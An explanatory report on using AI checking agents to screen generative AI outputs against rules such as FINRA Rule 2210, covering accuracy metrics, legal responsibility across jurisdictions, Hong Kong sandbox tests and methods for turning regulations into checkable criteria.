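# Using AI agents to check whether generative AI outputs comply with regulations and professional guidance

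## What a compliance-checking agent is

A compliance-checking agent, or checker, is an AI system that compares what another AI system (the generator) proposes to say or do with written rules. It tells a human expert (the reviewer) which rule the proposal may break and why, and the reviewer decides what happens to the proposal. A proposal can be a text, such as an email, a patient letter or a product label, or an action, such as a payment that a software agent is about to send.

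People were trying to automate compliance long before generative AI. In the 1980s researchers in London rewrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program, which could work out from a few facts whether a person was a citizen and list the provisions that led to the answer. Since the mid-2010s banks have bought "regtech", software that monitors transactions and files regulatory reports. These programs work best when the facts arrive in fixed fields, such as a date of birth or a sum of money. A generator writes free prose, so a program has to find the facts in it before it can apply any rule. Most recent checkers use language models for this reason.

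A checker needs the draft or proposed action, its context (who is sending it, to whom, and about what), and the rules. It returns a verdict of "compliant", "possible violation" or "cannot tell". A "possible violation" verdict comes with the rule, the passage that seems to break it, and the reason, and together these are called a flag. The violation is called "possible" because the reviewer decides whether the rule was broken.

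Working systems do not always return all of this. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026), set in the Canadian and Quebec context, describes a component that takes a text and returns a score between 0 and 1 with a short explanation. A score of 0.80 or lower triggers a series of corrections. The output format has no separate field for the rule or the passage, so a reviewer sees either one only if the explanation mentions it. The component stores no score when the language model answers that it has too little information or when the program cannot parse the model's reply. A builder would do better to record these two cases separately, so that a reviewer does not mistake a software fault for a finding about the draft.

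### One email, from draft to decision

A US broker asks a generator to write an email about a fund to the broker's retail customers (private individuals). The draft says the fund "will return 8% a year with no risk of loss".

The broker's software holds the draft back and passes it to the checker, along with the context: the sender is a broker, the readers are retail customers, and the product is a fund whose value can fall. One of the rules is Rule 2210 of FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers. The rule forbids FINRA's members to make promissory or misleading statements. "Misleading" is hard to apply directly, so the builder has derived a criterion from the rule, a question the checker can answer from the draft and its context. The criterion here might be "Does the message promise a particular return, or the absence of loss?"

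The email does both. The checker reports a possible violation of Rule 2210, quotes the ten words at issue, and explains that the fund's returns vary and investors can lose money. The flag goes to the reviewer. At a US broker, this is usually a registered principal, the licensed supervisor who must approve most retail communications before use. The reviewer can delete the sentence, send the draft back, or decide that the checker was wrong and approve the email.

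Whether a text complies can depend on its context. The same ten words break no rule on a training slide headed "Never write this", but a checker given only the words would flag the slide too.

*Who judges the judges?* (2026), which proposes a framework for monitoring language models' responses while they are in use, gives examples of such criteria in the checklist its human annotators used. A response fails one item if it does not clearly separate established facts from assumptions, predictions and estimates. It fails another if it reproduces identifiable personal data that the user's query did not contain. The broker's email fails the first, since 8% a year is at best a forecast, and passes the second.

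Some criteria can be checked without a language model. In *Agent Gym* (2026), a separate "investigation agent" observes the working agent. It starts with fixed checks in ordinary code to determine whether the working agent took each value from the correct source and whether it skipped a required validation step. Language-model checks come afterwards. In the broker's case, a plain text search can establish whether the email carries a required disclosure, but detecting a guarantee worded in an unexpected way requires interpreting the prose.

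### Why firms want such checks

Generative AI systems produce more text than experts can read. ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop* reports that finance teams spend 26% of the working week checking AI output, based on a 2026 poll of 270 chief financial officers by Datarails, a finance software company. The figure is the officers' own estimate, and the vendor that collected it has an interest in the problem, but even half that share would be a lot of time.

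The rules also change. Enhesa, a company that tracks regulation for businesses, counted 22,000 regulatory changes in 2025 and another 15,000 by mid-October 2026, according to *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it* (Wright, 2026).

Some financial firms already use AI for compliance work. ACA Group's *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI* presents a survey that ACA, a compliance consultancy, ran with a professional society in September 2026 among 261 of their clients and members. In the survey, 43% of firms used AI for compliance. The most common use was reviewing marketing and advertising, the category that includes the broker's email, which 41% of those firms did, or roughly 18% of the sample. Nine in ten of these users reported better efficiency. Those reports don't show whether the reviews were good, and only 38% of firms had a formal programme to test or validate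 AI outputs.

Much AI checking is more casual than this. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports a survey of UK business leaders by the research company GWI, in which 36% cross-checked AI output with a different AI tool. Asking a second chatbot whether an email looks all right is not a compliance check as defined here, because nobody has told the chatbot which rules to apply and its answer doesn't have to cite one.

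Enhesa surveyed compliance, legal, safety and sustainability staff at multinational companies. According to EHS Today's *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026), the survey found that 40% of compliance teams act on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review. Wright adds that they do so "always or often". In November 2026, Hodge (2026) wrote in Compliance Week's *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* that teams that skip checks on AI outputs are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine. This figure appears to come from the same survey.

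The 40% figure is a correlation, although the EHS Today headline says "results in." An understaffed team may both leave AI output unchecked and file late, and the late filings would bring fines even if the team checked the output. *Survey Links Unverified AI Guidance to Higher Regulatory Fines* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) reports that respondents connected unchecked output with incorrect filings, missed deadlines and failed audits, which makes a causal link more plausible but doesn't measure it. The figure also concerns human review of what AI tells companies about the law, so it doesn't show how many fines an automated checker would prevent.

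### Harm filters and system-level assessments

Two other kinds of tool are easy to confuse with a checker, and vendors sometimes sell all three under the word "compliance".

A harm filter sorts text into fixed categories of dangerous content. Many harm filters are guard models, which are language models trained to classify inputs, outputs or actions as allowed or not. A well-known example is Llama Guard, which Inan and colleagues at Meta released in 2023. Its original categories included violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons and self-harm. The broker's email fits none of them, since it is polite and the only harm it does is financial. A later version of Llama Guard added a category for specialized advice, including financial advice, but flagging the email under that category would show only that it gives such advice, which a broker may do. The email is objectionable because of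 a specific provision that binds its sender.

The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since a developer can give a guard model new categories that paraphrase a regulation. A practical way to tell the difference is to change the rule and see whether the verdict changes with it. If FINRA's rule permitted guarantees, a checker should pass the email, but a classifier that has only learned what dubious marketing looks like would still flag it. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) calls this property rule sensitivity and aims to audit it in compliance systems built on language models.

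System-level assessment tools check an AI system or its documentation, rather than individual outputs, against a law such as the EU AI Act, which places duties on those who build and deploy AI. COMPL-AI, which researchers at ETH Zurich, the institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow published in 2024, runs a suite of benchmarks on a language model and compares the results with requirements drawn from the Act. The results are useful to know before buying a model, but they don't show whether a particular email complies. A generator with excellent documentation and good benchmark scores can still write an email that promises 8% a year, and many of the emails from a generator that fails its assessment may be lawful.

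### Regulation, guidance and internal policy

"Rule" here covers any single provision that a checker applies, and provisions differ in how much room they leave.

Binding regulation leaves firms the least discretion, but it can still be vague. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to create product specifications, procedures and production records. The FDA wrote that a firm using AI to help write such documents must review them for accuracy and for compliance with manufacturing standards, and that not doing so violates 21 CFR 211.22(c), a federal drug regulation. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) describes the letter and notes that the FDA has not made clear how much review is enough. FINRA's Rule 2210 is also binding, because brokers must follow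 FINRA's rules as members even though it is a private body.

Professional guidance is what a profession or regulator advises its members to do, and it may allow justified departures. NICE, which publishes clinical guidelines for England, expects doctors to take its recommendations into account but leaves them free to decide otherwise for an individual patient. If a generator drafts a treatment letter that proposes a different first drug from the one the guideline recommends, a checker should point out the difference and tell the reviewer whether the letter or the patient's record contains a reason for it. It should not report the letter as a breach of law, because the patient's history may justify the choice.

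Internal policy consists of the rules an organisation sets for itself, which are often stricter than regulation to leave a margin of safety. The broker might forbid any percentage return in a retail email, even with caveats. An email that accurately gave the fund's past return, with the proper warnings, would then break the broker's policy but quite possibly no regulation. The "8% a year" email breaks both the policy and regulation. An item's violated-rule set is all the rules it breaks.

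A flag therefore has to include the type of rule as well as its name. The reviewer can waive the broker's own policy or accept a reasoned departure from guidance, but cannot waive Rule 2210 or accept a departure from it. Automating the check does not remove the legal question of who is responsible for that decision.

### Before release and afterwards

The agent checks the broker's email before it goes out, when a correction takes a few minutes and no customer has seen the claim. This delays every email until the agent has checked it, and flagged emails must also wait for a person to review them.

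A check after release reviews all or a sample of the outputs that have already been sent. Financial firms have long run such checks, called communications surveillance, in which software searches staff messages for signs of misconduct and staff investigate the alerts. This kind of check comes too late to stop an email, but it can use evidence that did not exist when the email was drafted, such as a customer's reply showing that she took the 8% as a guarantee, or a pattern across hundreds of messages that each looked harmless.

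Later checks also depend on the records the firm kept. Without the draft, its context and the version of the rule then in force, nobody can repeat the check. *The regulatory readiness problem hiding in plain sight*, a TechRadar article by an executive at Arctera, reports that 55% of organizations have core AI policies, training and review steps in place, while 19% have the logging, retention, detection and scoring controls to prove what happened. Arctera sells surveillance software, so it has a commercial interest in these figures.

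### Measuring accuracy on ten items

Suppose the broker gives a checker ten emails that experts have already judged. Four break a rule and six do not.

| | Breaks a rule | Breaks no rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Checker does not flag it | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Recall is the share of real violations that the checker flags. The checker flagged three of four, so its recall is 75%, and the email it missed would have gone out to customers.

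The false-positive rate is the share of compliant items that the checker flags, here two of six, or 33%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here three of five, or 60%. People often confuse the two because the same two mistaken flags raise the false-positive rate and lower precision. Precision affects the reviewer more directly, since it measures how often a flag they open points to a real violation.

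F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, which makes it harder for a checker to score well by neglecting one. A checker that flagged all ten emails would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 40%. The ordinary average would be 0.70, but F1 is 0.57. F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, which doesn't suit a broker who would be fined for a missed guarantee but would spend only two minutes reading a false alarm.

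Evaluators need to decide how to score "cannot tell" before they start counting. If the checker had returned "cannot tell" for the fourth bad email, recall would still be 75% because the checker raised no flag, even though a sensible workflow would send that email to the reviewer.

The base rate is the share of all items that actually violate a rule, which is four in ten in this set. It is a property of the generator's output, not of the checker, but precision depends heavily on it. If only one email in a hundred broke a rule, a checker with the same recall and false-positive rate would raise mostly false alarms.

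## Who stays responsible when the check is automated

The checker in the ten-email example missed one of the four bad emails. If the broker had sent that email, it would have broken Rule 2210 despite the checker's "compliant" verdict. Before writing any code, a builder has to know who is responsible for a missed violation, which items a person must approve regardless of the verdict, and what records the firm must keep.

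If a rule requires a firm to take reasonable care, for example in supervising its staff, an automated check that finds no problems can help the firm show that it did. But some rules require a particular result, for example that an email does not mislead, and a misleading email breaks such a rule even if it passed the check.

### The broker's duties to FINRA

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires every member firm to run a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, issued in June 2024, FINRA reminded members that its rules are technology-neutral and apply to generative AI as to any other tool. FINRA anticipates in the notice that firms will use generative AI within the supervisory system itself, and it expects their procedures to cover model risk, data privacy and integrity, and the model's reliability and accuracy. FINRA therefore permits an automated check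 without requiring one. In its published answers on the advertising rules, FINRA adds that a firm is responsible for its communications whether a person or an AI wrote them.

Whether a person must approve a message depends on the size of its audience. A message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within any 30 days is a "retail communication", which usually needs a principal's approval. The same message to 25 or fewer is "correspondence", which the broker can send without prior approval and review later based on risk. Automated screening saves the most work on correspondence. But the software has to count recipients across sendings, because a draft that goes to 20 retail investors on Monday and 10 others on Thursday becomes a retail communication.

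In its 2026 annual oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA listed the risk that AI agents act without human validation and approval. It suggested that firms monitor what their agents do and decide where to put a person in the loop, but these suggestions do not add to the rules.

If the checker misses a promise of 8% a year in a broker's email, FINRA can charge the broker under Rule 2210 for the email and, if the supervision was unreasonable, under Rule 3110. Good test results for the checker would help the broker defend against the supervision charge. They might also reduce the penalty for the email, since FINRA considers whether a firm had reasonable controls when it sets sanctions. A contract with the checker's vendor may entitle the broker to compensation, but FINRA reminds members in Notice 21-29 that they remain responsible for tasks they outsource.

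### Britain and the European Union

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) explained in *AI and the FCA* (2025) that it plans no special rules for AI and relies on its existing ones. Under these rules, a British firm sending the broker's email would have to make it fair, clear and not misleading. The rules do not mention automated checkers, so a firm may use one.

British rules also make named senior managers answerable for particular parts of a firm. After a breach, the FCA can act against the responsible manager if it shows that they did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. If the automated checker found no problems and there is evidence that it is accurate, that could help the manager, but the firm would still be in breach. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA for guidance on how much assurance about AI it expects senior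 managers to have.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that score people's creditworthiness. It would not normally cover a generator of marketing emails. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

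A checker can assist these people but cannot replace them, because Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons. Under the Act, a system that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to conform, but a checker's approval does not create that presumption.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (National Law Review, July 2026).

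### Lawyers and doctors

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, comes closest to explaining when a professional may rely on an AI tool without checking everything. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not necessarily read them all if she has already read a smaller subset herself and found the tool's summaries of those contracts accurate.

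The same reasoning would support relying on a well-tested checker for routine documents, but not for court filings, where the lawyer must review the AI's output, including its citations, and correct any errors before submission. The opinion does not address using one AI to check another, and it leaves the lawyer fully responsible for the work in every case. It is advisory, since state courts and bars set and enforce the binding rules.

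The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, adopted guidance in April 2024 that holds doctors responsible for their use of AI and accountable for any harm. A doctor who follows an AI's recommendation needs a clinical rationale for doing so, and following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. An AI checker might confirm that a treatment letter proposes the drug the guideline recommends, but the doctor still has to know why that drug suits the patient.

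None of these five bodies of rules and guidance requires an automated check, and none makes a clean one a complete defence.

| | Automated checking | What a person must still do | What a clean check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Permitted | Approve most retail communications before use | Evidence of reasonable supervision |
| FCA | No specific rule, so permitted | Answer for the area as its senior manager | Evidence that the manager took reasonable steps |
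| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Silent | Oversee high-risk systems, with power to override them | Supporting evidence, with no presumption of conformity |
| ABA Opinion 512 | Silent on a second AI; permits reliance on a tested tool for some tasks | Review AI output before filing it in court | Evidence of competence |
| Federation of State Medical Boards | Silent | Make the decision and have a clinical reason for it | Evidence of care |

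The last column is partly inference because these texts were written before any reported case in which a firm or professional defended a violation by saying they had relied on an AI checker.

The builder must therefore send some items to a person based on their type. The broker's software should hold every retail communication for a principal, even if the checker has passed it, and the principal has to read it. FINRA states in its material on reviewing correspondence that merely opening a message is not sufficient review, and busy reviewers tend to accept the software's results.

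### Records to keep

Rule 2210 requires brokers to keep a copy of each retail communication for three years, along with the dates of first and last use, the name of the principal who approved it and the date of approval. A broker that reviews correspondence must be able to show who reviewed which messages and when, and what the firm did about any significant problem. The EU AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months.

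A broker that wants to use the checker's verdict as evidence has to keep the draft, its context, the version of the rule, the checker's version, the verdict with its reason, and the reviewer's decision. FINRA's 2026 oversight report also mentions logging prompts and outputs and tracking which model version a firm used. These records can also count against the broker. If the checker flagged the 8% promise and the principal approved it anyway, the log proves that the firm had a warning, so the principal should write down why they disagreed.

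### Hong Kong's tests of AI against AI

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks, runs a sandbox where banks try out generative AI and receive feedback from HKMA. *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (HKMA, 2025) describes the first cohort, 15 use cases from ten banks. In one type of task, which resembled a compliance check, a model applied a bank's own rules to sort cases under labels such as "high risk", "flagged for review" and "clear". The model's accuracy depended on well-defined criteria, carefully written prompts and sometimes further training.

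HKMA (2025) chose 27 use cases from 20 banks for the second cohort and made "A.I. vs. A.I." a theme, with automated quality checks on AI-generated outputs as the main example. A quality check is broader than a compliance check because it may look for factual errors or poor style without applying any rule.

Results came out on 15 October 2026. The Standard's *HKMA launches ‘ART’ Framework to guide responsible AI use in banking* reports that they included a risk-analysis agent that cut query times by 95% "with full accuracy" and wealth-management chatbots that scored above 99 out of 100 for accuracy and relevance. These figures measure how well the banks' systems did their own work, not what share of bad outputs a second AI caught or how often it raised a false alarm.

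The closest thing to a detection result concerns fraud. Biometric Update's *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox* reports that none of about 20 deepfake attempts got past HSBC's controls, but cautions that the banks have published little about their test methods. With no misses in 20 attempts, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

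HKMA has also published a report on the second cohort that covers good practice in using AI against AI, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01 (*金管局推動銀行業負責任應用AI 將就代理式治理監管框架作諮詢*). On the same day, HKMA replaced its 2019 AI principles with supervisory guidance that requires clear ownership and human oversight throughout an AI system's life.

The tests have not changed HKMA's position that banks are accountable for their use of AI. Its head of enforcement said that if HKMA finds problems in a bank's internal controls, it will never accept the excuse that the machine caused them (*Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA*, The Standard, 2026). Hong Kong's securities regulator goes further for investment advice. Its November 2024 circular treated recommendations by AI language models as high-risk and required a person to review the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the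 client.

The next round of tests will move from checking texts to checking actions. The Standard's *Hong Kong unveils first cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++* describes 36 use cases, some of which will test how AI can oversee the actions of other AI applications in work such as payments and insurance claims. Technical trials are due to start in late 2026.

### Making rules wait for the tools

Human approval is slow, and some researchers doubt it can remain the main safeguard. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) argue that people will be unable to keep AI systems compliant by hand. AI systems now combine many models, often from outside suppliers, and developers change them constantly, so a system may have changed by the time a human assessor finishes. Marino and Lane focus on whether whole systems comply with laws such as the EU AI Act, but much of their reasoning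 also applies to single outputs.

They propose two programs working in a loop. An "Inspector" identifies the provision that the system breaks and the part at fault. A "Mechanic" makes the repair, for instance by cleaning a dataset or retraining a model, and the Inspector runs again until it finds nothing wrong. They most want to avoid a wrong finding of compliance, because no repair follows it. They call this error a false positive, but this report calls it a missed violation, and avoiding it requires high recall.

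Marino and Lane want the repaired system to go live automatically, since waiting for a person would use up the time the loop saves. The broker could not do this with its retail emails, because a principal has to approve the corrected version too. Marino and Lane also concede that if compliance has grey areas, a program that returns only yes or no loses much of its value.

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, ask what lawmakers should do if AI compliance tools become good and cheap. One of the two legal scholars favours significant regulation of AI and the other a more hands-off approach. They cite an estimate that an average US firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. They predict that AI agents will take over many of the tasks people do at a computer, such as evaluating models, following changes in the law and filing reports, which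 should reduce the cost of complying with a given level of regulation.

This helps only if the tools are available by the time the duties take effect. If a legislature regulates first and hopes cheap tools will follow, it may burden small firms for years. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a law until AI can largely automate compliance with it.

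Their example is a bill that would fine anyone who exports the weights of certain AI models (the numbers that make up a trained model) without authorisation. It covers models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that substantially help a non-expert engineer a pathogen. Testing for that help currently takes expensive human experts. The bill would come into force one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could decide whether a model is covered, with false-positive and false-negative rates of at most 1% each. The system would have to cost no more than $10,000 per evaluation, be available to all regulated firms on fair terms, and produce a summary for human review. The numbers are illustrative.

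O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest rewarding firms that use an approved tool properly. Regulators might inspect such firms less often, or presume that they complied unless someone proves otherwise. That presumption would do little to protect the broker over the 8% email, because the email's wording is itself proof of non-compliance. A stronger version would treat proper use of the tool as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would stop a misled customer from suing for negligence. They would deny any such protection to a firm that gave the tool incomplete or misleading information.

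They acknowledge several weaknesses. Some duties need human input or a fixed waiting period, and AI cannot make either much cheaper. Measuring how much a tool reduces costs would be hard. The dangers may also arrive before the tools do, in which case the trigger delays a law that people already need. A shorter version of the argument, Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, replies that an AI too weak to automate compliance probably also poses less risk, at least where risk grows with general capability. That offers little reassurance about the pathogen bill, because a model could become useful to an amateur biologist well before any tool could reliably detect that it had.

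The accuracy condition may be impossible to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a tool misses no more than 1% of covered models, an evaluator would need to run it on about 300 models known to be covered without a miss. There are unlikely to be 300 independent models that expensive and that dangerous. The large AI developers are also the firms best able to build this tool, and they have a reason not to finish it, because doing so would bring the law into force against them. This may weaken the incentive O'Keefe and Frazier expect the trigger to give developers to build compliance tools by creating a market for them.

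The sample bill makes the Secretary of Commerce responsible for certifying the tool. The authors admit that nothing in the text forces the Secretary to decide, so an administration opposed to the law could leave it dormant. A Secretary eager to regulate could instead approve a tool too readily by accepting the vendor's own test results. The bill also has no procedure for withdrawing approval if newer models make the tool ineffective.

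Independent certifiers are a possible answer. Hadfield and Clark proposed in 2023 that governments license private regulators and supervise their results, and O'Keefe and Frazier see a similarity to their own scheme. Marino and Lane suggest that an auditor or a regulator could run the Inspector while the developer keeps the Mechanic, so that the developer, which gains from a favourable verdict, doesn't make it. They note, however, that an outside Inspector may see too little of the system to report exactly what is wrong with it.

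## Turning regulations and professional guidance into checkable criteria

Whoever runs the checker, someone first has to turn the rules into criteria. The work goes in this order:

1. Find the rules that apply, given the jurisdiction, the audience, the product and the date.
2. Split each rule into conditions, prohibitions, duties and exceptions.
3. Write criteria for the parts.
4. Mark which criteria the checker can answer from the draft and which need outside facts.
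5. Have experts approve the criteria.
6. Record which version of the rule each criterion comes from and when that version applies.

Mistakes in the first step are the hardest to notice later, because a checker that lacks a rule reports no violations of it.

### Which rules apply

The same sentence can be subject to different rules depending on who sends it. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues at Bloomberg, 2025) compares the duties of different kinds of financial firm. A US investment adviser may have to put its client's interest first at all times. A broker owes a somewhat less strict duty to retail customers, and a less strict one still to institutional clients. General-purpose safety rules miss these differences. One widely used benchmark accepts financial advice from a chatbot if it comes with a disclaimer, but Gehrmann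 and colleagues point out that this may not satisfy the rules that bind a financial firm.

The audience also matters, and the recipient list may not be enough to identify it. FINRA's Rule 2210, *Communications with the Public*, forbids a broker to treat a message as institutional if the broker has reason to believe that someone will forward it to a retail investor. The product can add further duties. If the fund in the example email is a mutual fund, the broker must file the email with FINRA within ten business days of first using it.

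Ordinary code can select most of the applicable rules using fixed fields, such as the sender's registration, the type and number of recipients, the product and the sending date. If one of these fields is empty, the checker should return "cannot tell", because it can't determine which rules apply.

### Splitting Rule 2210(d)

Paragraph (d)(1)(F) of Rule 2210, a single sentence, bars a broker's communications from predicting or projecting performance, implying that past performance will recur, or making exaggerated or unwarranted claims, opinions or forecasts. It exempts certain illustrations of mathematical principles, investment analysis tools that comply with another FINRA rule, and price targets in research reports. A price target must have a reasonable basis, and the report must disclose the valuation methods and the risks that could keep the price from reaching the target.

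Paragraph (F) contains three prohibitions and three exceptions, one of which has further conditions. If a builder turned all of this into one question, nobody could interpret the answers. The exceptions lift only the prohibitions in paragraph (F), so a price target that meets every condition can still break paragraph (B), which bans false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading statements. The builder has to link each exception to the prohibition it lifts, so that meeting an exception doesn't excuse the whole email.

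If an email breaks a prohibition, the checker can quote the offending passage in the flag. An email can also break a duty by omitting required content. For example, paragraph (D) requires balanced treatment of risks and potential benefits. If an email never mentions risk, the checker has no passage to quote and must say in the flag what is missing.

Criteria need to reflect how the regulator interprets a rule as well as the rule's text. Paragraph (F) doesn't mention targeted returns, but FINRA has long read it to cover them, according to *Amendments To FINRA Rule 2210 Permit Use Of Projected Performance* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. The paragraph therefore also covers a statement such as "We aim for 8% a year". PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, quotes a FINRA notice that lists yields, income, dividends and capital appreciation percentages among the things retail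 communications may not project.

Other interpretations narrow the rule. Legal 500's *FINRA Opens The Door To Projected Returns In Private Fund Marketing* (2026) reports that FINRA's staff allowed reasonable forecasts of a company's operating figures, which they distinguished from projections of investors' returns. "The company expects sales to grow by 8%" may therefore pass, while "your investment will grow by 8%" fails. A criterion that prohibited all forecasts would flag both.

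### Six criteria for the broker's email

FINRA publishes questions for firms to consider. The first question in its *Communications with the Public* concerns whether a firm's communications include material information. These questions are a good starting point, but they cover a firm's communications as a whole, and a checker needs questions about a single draft.

The six criteria below cover the parts of Rule 2210(d) that matter most to the example email. A "yes" always indicates a possible violation, so the reviewer doesn't have to work out which answer is bad.

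| Criterion | Source | What the checker needs | Answer for "will return 8% a year with no risk of loss" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the email promise a return, or the absence of loss? | (d)(1)(B) | The draft | Yes, both |
| 2. Does it predict or target a future return, or imply that past performance will recur? | (d)(1)(F) | The draft, plus the type of document and the audience to test the exceptions | Yes, and no exception applies |
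| 3. Does it describe benefits without a balanced account of the risks? | (d)(1)(D) | The draft | Yes, it denies the risk |
| 4. Does it make a factual claim that the fund's documents contradict or fail to support? | (d)(1)(A) and (B) | The draft and the prospectus | Yes, the fund's value can fall |
| 5. Does it omit a material fact or qualification whose absence makes it misleading? | (d)(1)(A) | The whole email and the prospectus | Yes, the possibility of loss |
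| 6. Does it fail to show the broker's name prominently? | (d)(3) | The whole email as customers will see it | Cannot tell from this sentence |

Criteria 1 and 2 both catch the 8% claim, but they have to stay separate because the exceptions for projections don't excuse promises. "We target 8% a year" is a projection, and an exception might cover it for some readers. "Will return 8% a year" is both a projection and a promise, and paragraph (B) forbids promises whoever the reader is.

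Checking criterion 4 requires the prospectus, which the email doesn't contain. Without it, a language model may answer from its general knowledge that funds can lose money. That answer would be right here, but the model could wrongly flag the same words about a bank deposit that the US government insures. The checker should return "cannot tell" when the prospectus is missing.

A correction can also trigger new rules. Suppose the reviewer replaces the promise with the fund's actual return last year. If the fund is a mutual fund, paragraph (d)(5) will usually require standardised performance figures, the maximum sales charge and the fund's total annual expense ratio. The checker has to select the rules again for the corrected draft, because rerunning only the criteria that failed would miss these new requirements.

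### A clinical guideline with strong and weak recommendations

A doctor, unlike a broker under Rule 2210, may have good reason to depart from a guideline, and the wording of the recommendation indicates how likely that is. NICE generally writes "offer" when it is confident that a treatment will do more good than harm for the vast majority of patients. It writes "consider" when the case is less clear-cut and the choice depends more on the patient's preferences.

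In its 2019 guideline on high blood pressure, NICE told doctors to "offer" drugs, along with lifestyle advice, to adults with persistent stage 2 hypertension, the middle of three grades. It told them to "consider" drugs for adults under 60 with stage 1 hypertension and a ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease below 10%.

Suppose a generator drafts a letter to a 48-year-old woman that recommends exercise and less salt but no drug. Her record shows stage 1 hypertension and a risk of 6%. The criterion is "Does the letter or the record show that the doctor considered a drug?" If neither does, the flag might read, "The guideline makes a weak recommendation to consider a drug. The letter doesn't include one, and the record doesn't explain why. Leaving it out may be right for this patient."

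If the record showed stage 2 hypertension, the same letter would depart from a strong recommendation. The criterion would then be "Does the letter offer a drug or, if not, is the reason in the record?" In its flag, the agent should tell the doctor that most such patients benefit from a drug and ask for her reason before the letter goes out. The reason may be simple, such as the patient having already refused.

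The builder has to store the strength of each recommendation with its criterion. If one criterion, "Does the letter follow the guideline?", covered both cases, the doctor would see identical warnings about a routine choice and a probable mistake, and might soon ignore both. The checker also needs more outside facts here than in the broker's case. It can find a promise by reading the email, but it needs the patient's blood pressure to apply either recommendation, and the patient's age and risk score as well to apply the weak one.

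### Deriving categories from 3,120 documents

An expert can split one rule by hand, but a bank must follow thousands of provisions. *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) automated much of the first pass of this work for Chinese financial regulation. The team collected 3,120 public documents from the main regulators and used a large language model to extract "compliance points", such as prohibited behaviours and examples of violations. A second model converted each point into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A clustering program then grouped points with similar embeddings, and the team summarised the groups into categories without having to define them beforehand.

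Three senior financial experts reviewed the result independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They separated overlapping categories, such as "Illegal Fundraising" and "Unauthorized Investment Advice", and added subcategories that the regulations only imply and the automated extraction had missed. Clearer instructions to the model might reduce the overlaps, but finding omissions takes someone who already knows the field.

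The final list has 11 categories and 35 subcategories. The categories include money laundering, lending fraud, foreign exchange violations, consumer rights violations and poor documentation. Dou and colleagues used them to train a guard model, which beat much larger general-purpose models on the researchers' own test.

However, a category is less specific than a criterion. The guard model labels a text safe or unsafe and names the subcategories it violates. From the label "Consumer rights violation", a reviewer can learn roughly what is wrong, but not which provision applies, when it took effect, or what exceptions it has. A broker who adopted this method would need to keep a link from each compliance point to the paragraph it came from.

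For each question that sought help with a violation, the team generated a lawful one in nearly the same words, so "How to fabricate financial statements" became "How to identify fabricated financial statements". A builder can test a criterion on similar pairs. Criterion 1 should flag "This fund will return 8% a year" and pass "Nobody can promise that this fund will return 8% a year". If it flags both, it is matching words that the two sentences share.

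### From provisions to executable code

*Compliance-to-Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) breaks 361 regulations for companies listed on the Beijing Stock Exchange into 1,159 "compliance units", each the smallest statement that someone can act on. A unit has a subject (who must comply), a condition (when the rule applies), a constraint (what they must or must not do) and contextual information, such as the source or an exception.

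In this format, Rule 2210's ban on projections has the broker as its subject, sending a communication as its condition, and "do not project performance" as its constraint. The exception for price targets could be a second unit that refers to the first.

Li and colleagues recorded 864 such links of four types. A unit may refer to another, cancel it, apply only if the other is met, or depend on compliance with it. About 61% of the links are plain references. Only 2% are cancellations, although the annotators could also note an exception inside a unit. Two annotators working separately on 180 units had a kappa of 0.866, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Experts can evidently split rules consistently, at least when the rules are fairly clear.

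The team then selected units that a program could assess, identified 68 recurring patterns of logic in them, and wrote Python code for these patterns. They varied the numbers and constraints, as a legislature might when amending a threshold, to make 307 coding tasks for language models. The model has to fill in only one or two missing lines in 70% of the tasks and write the whole program in 19%.

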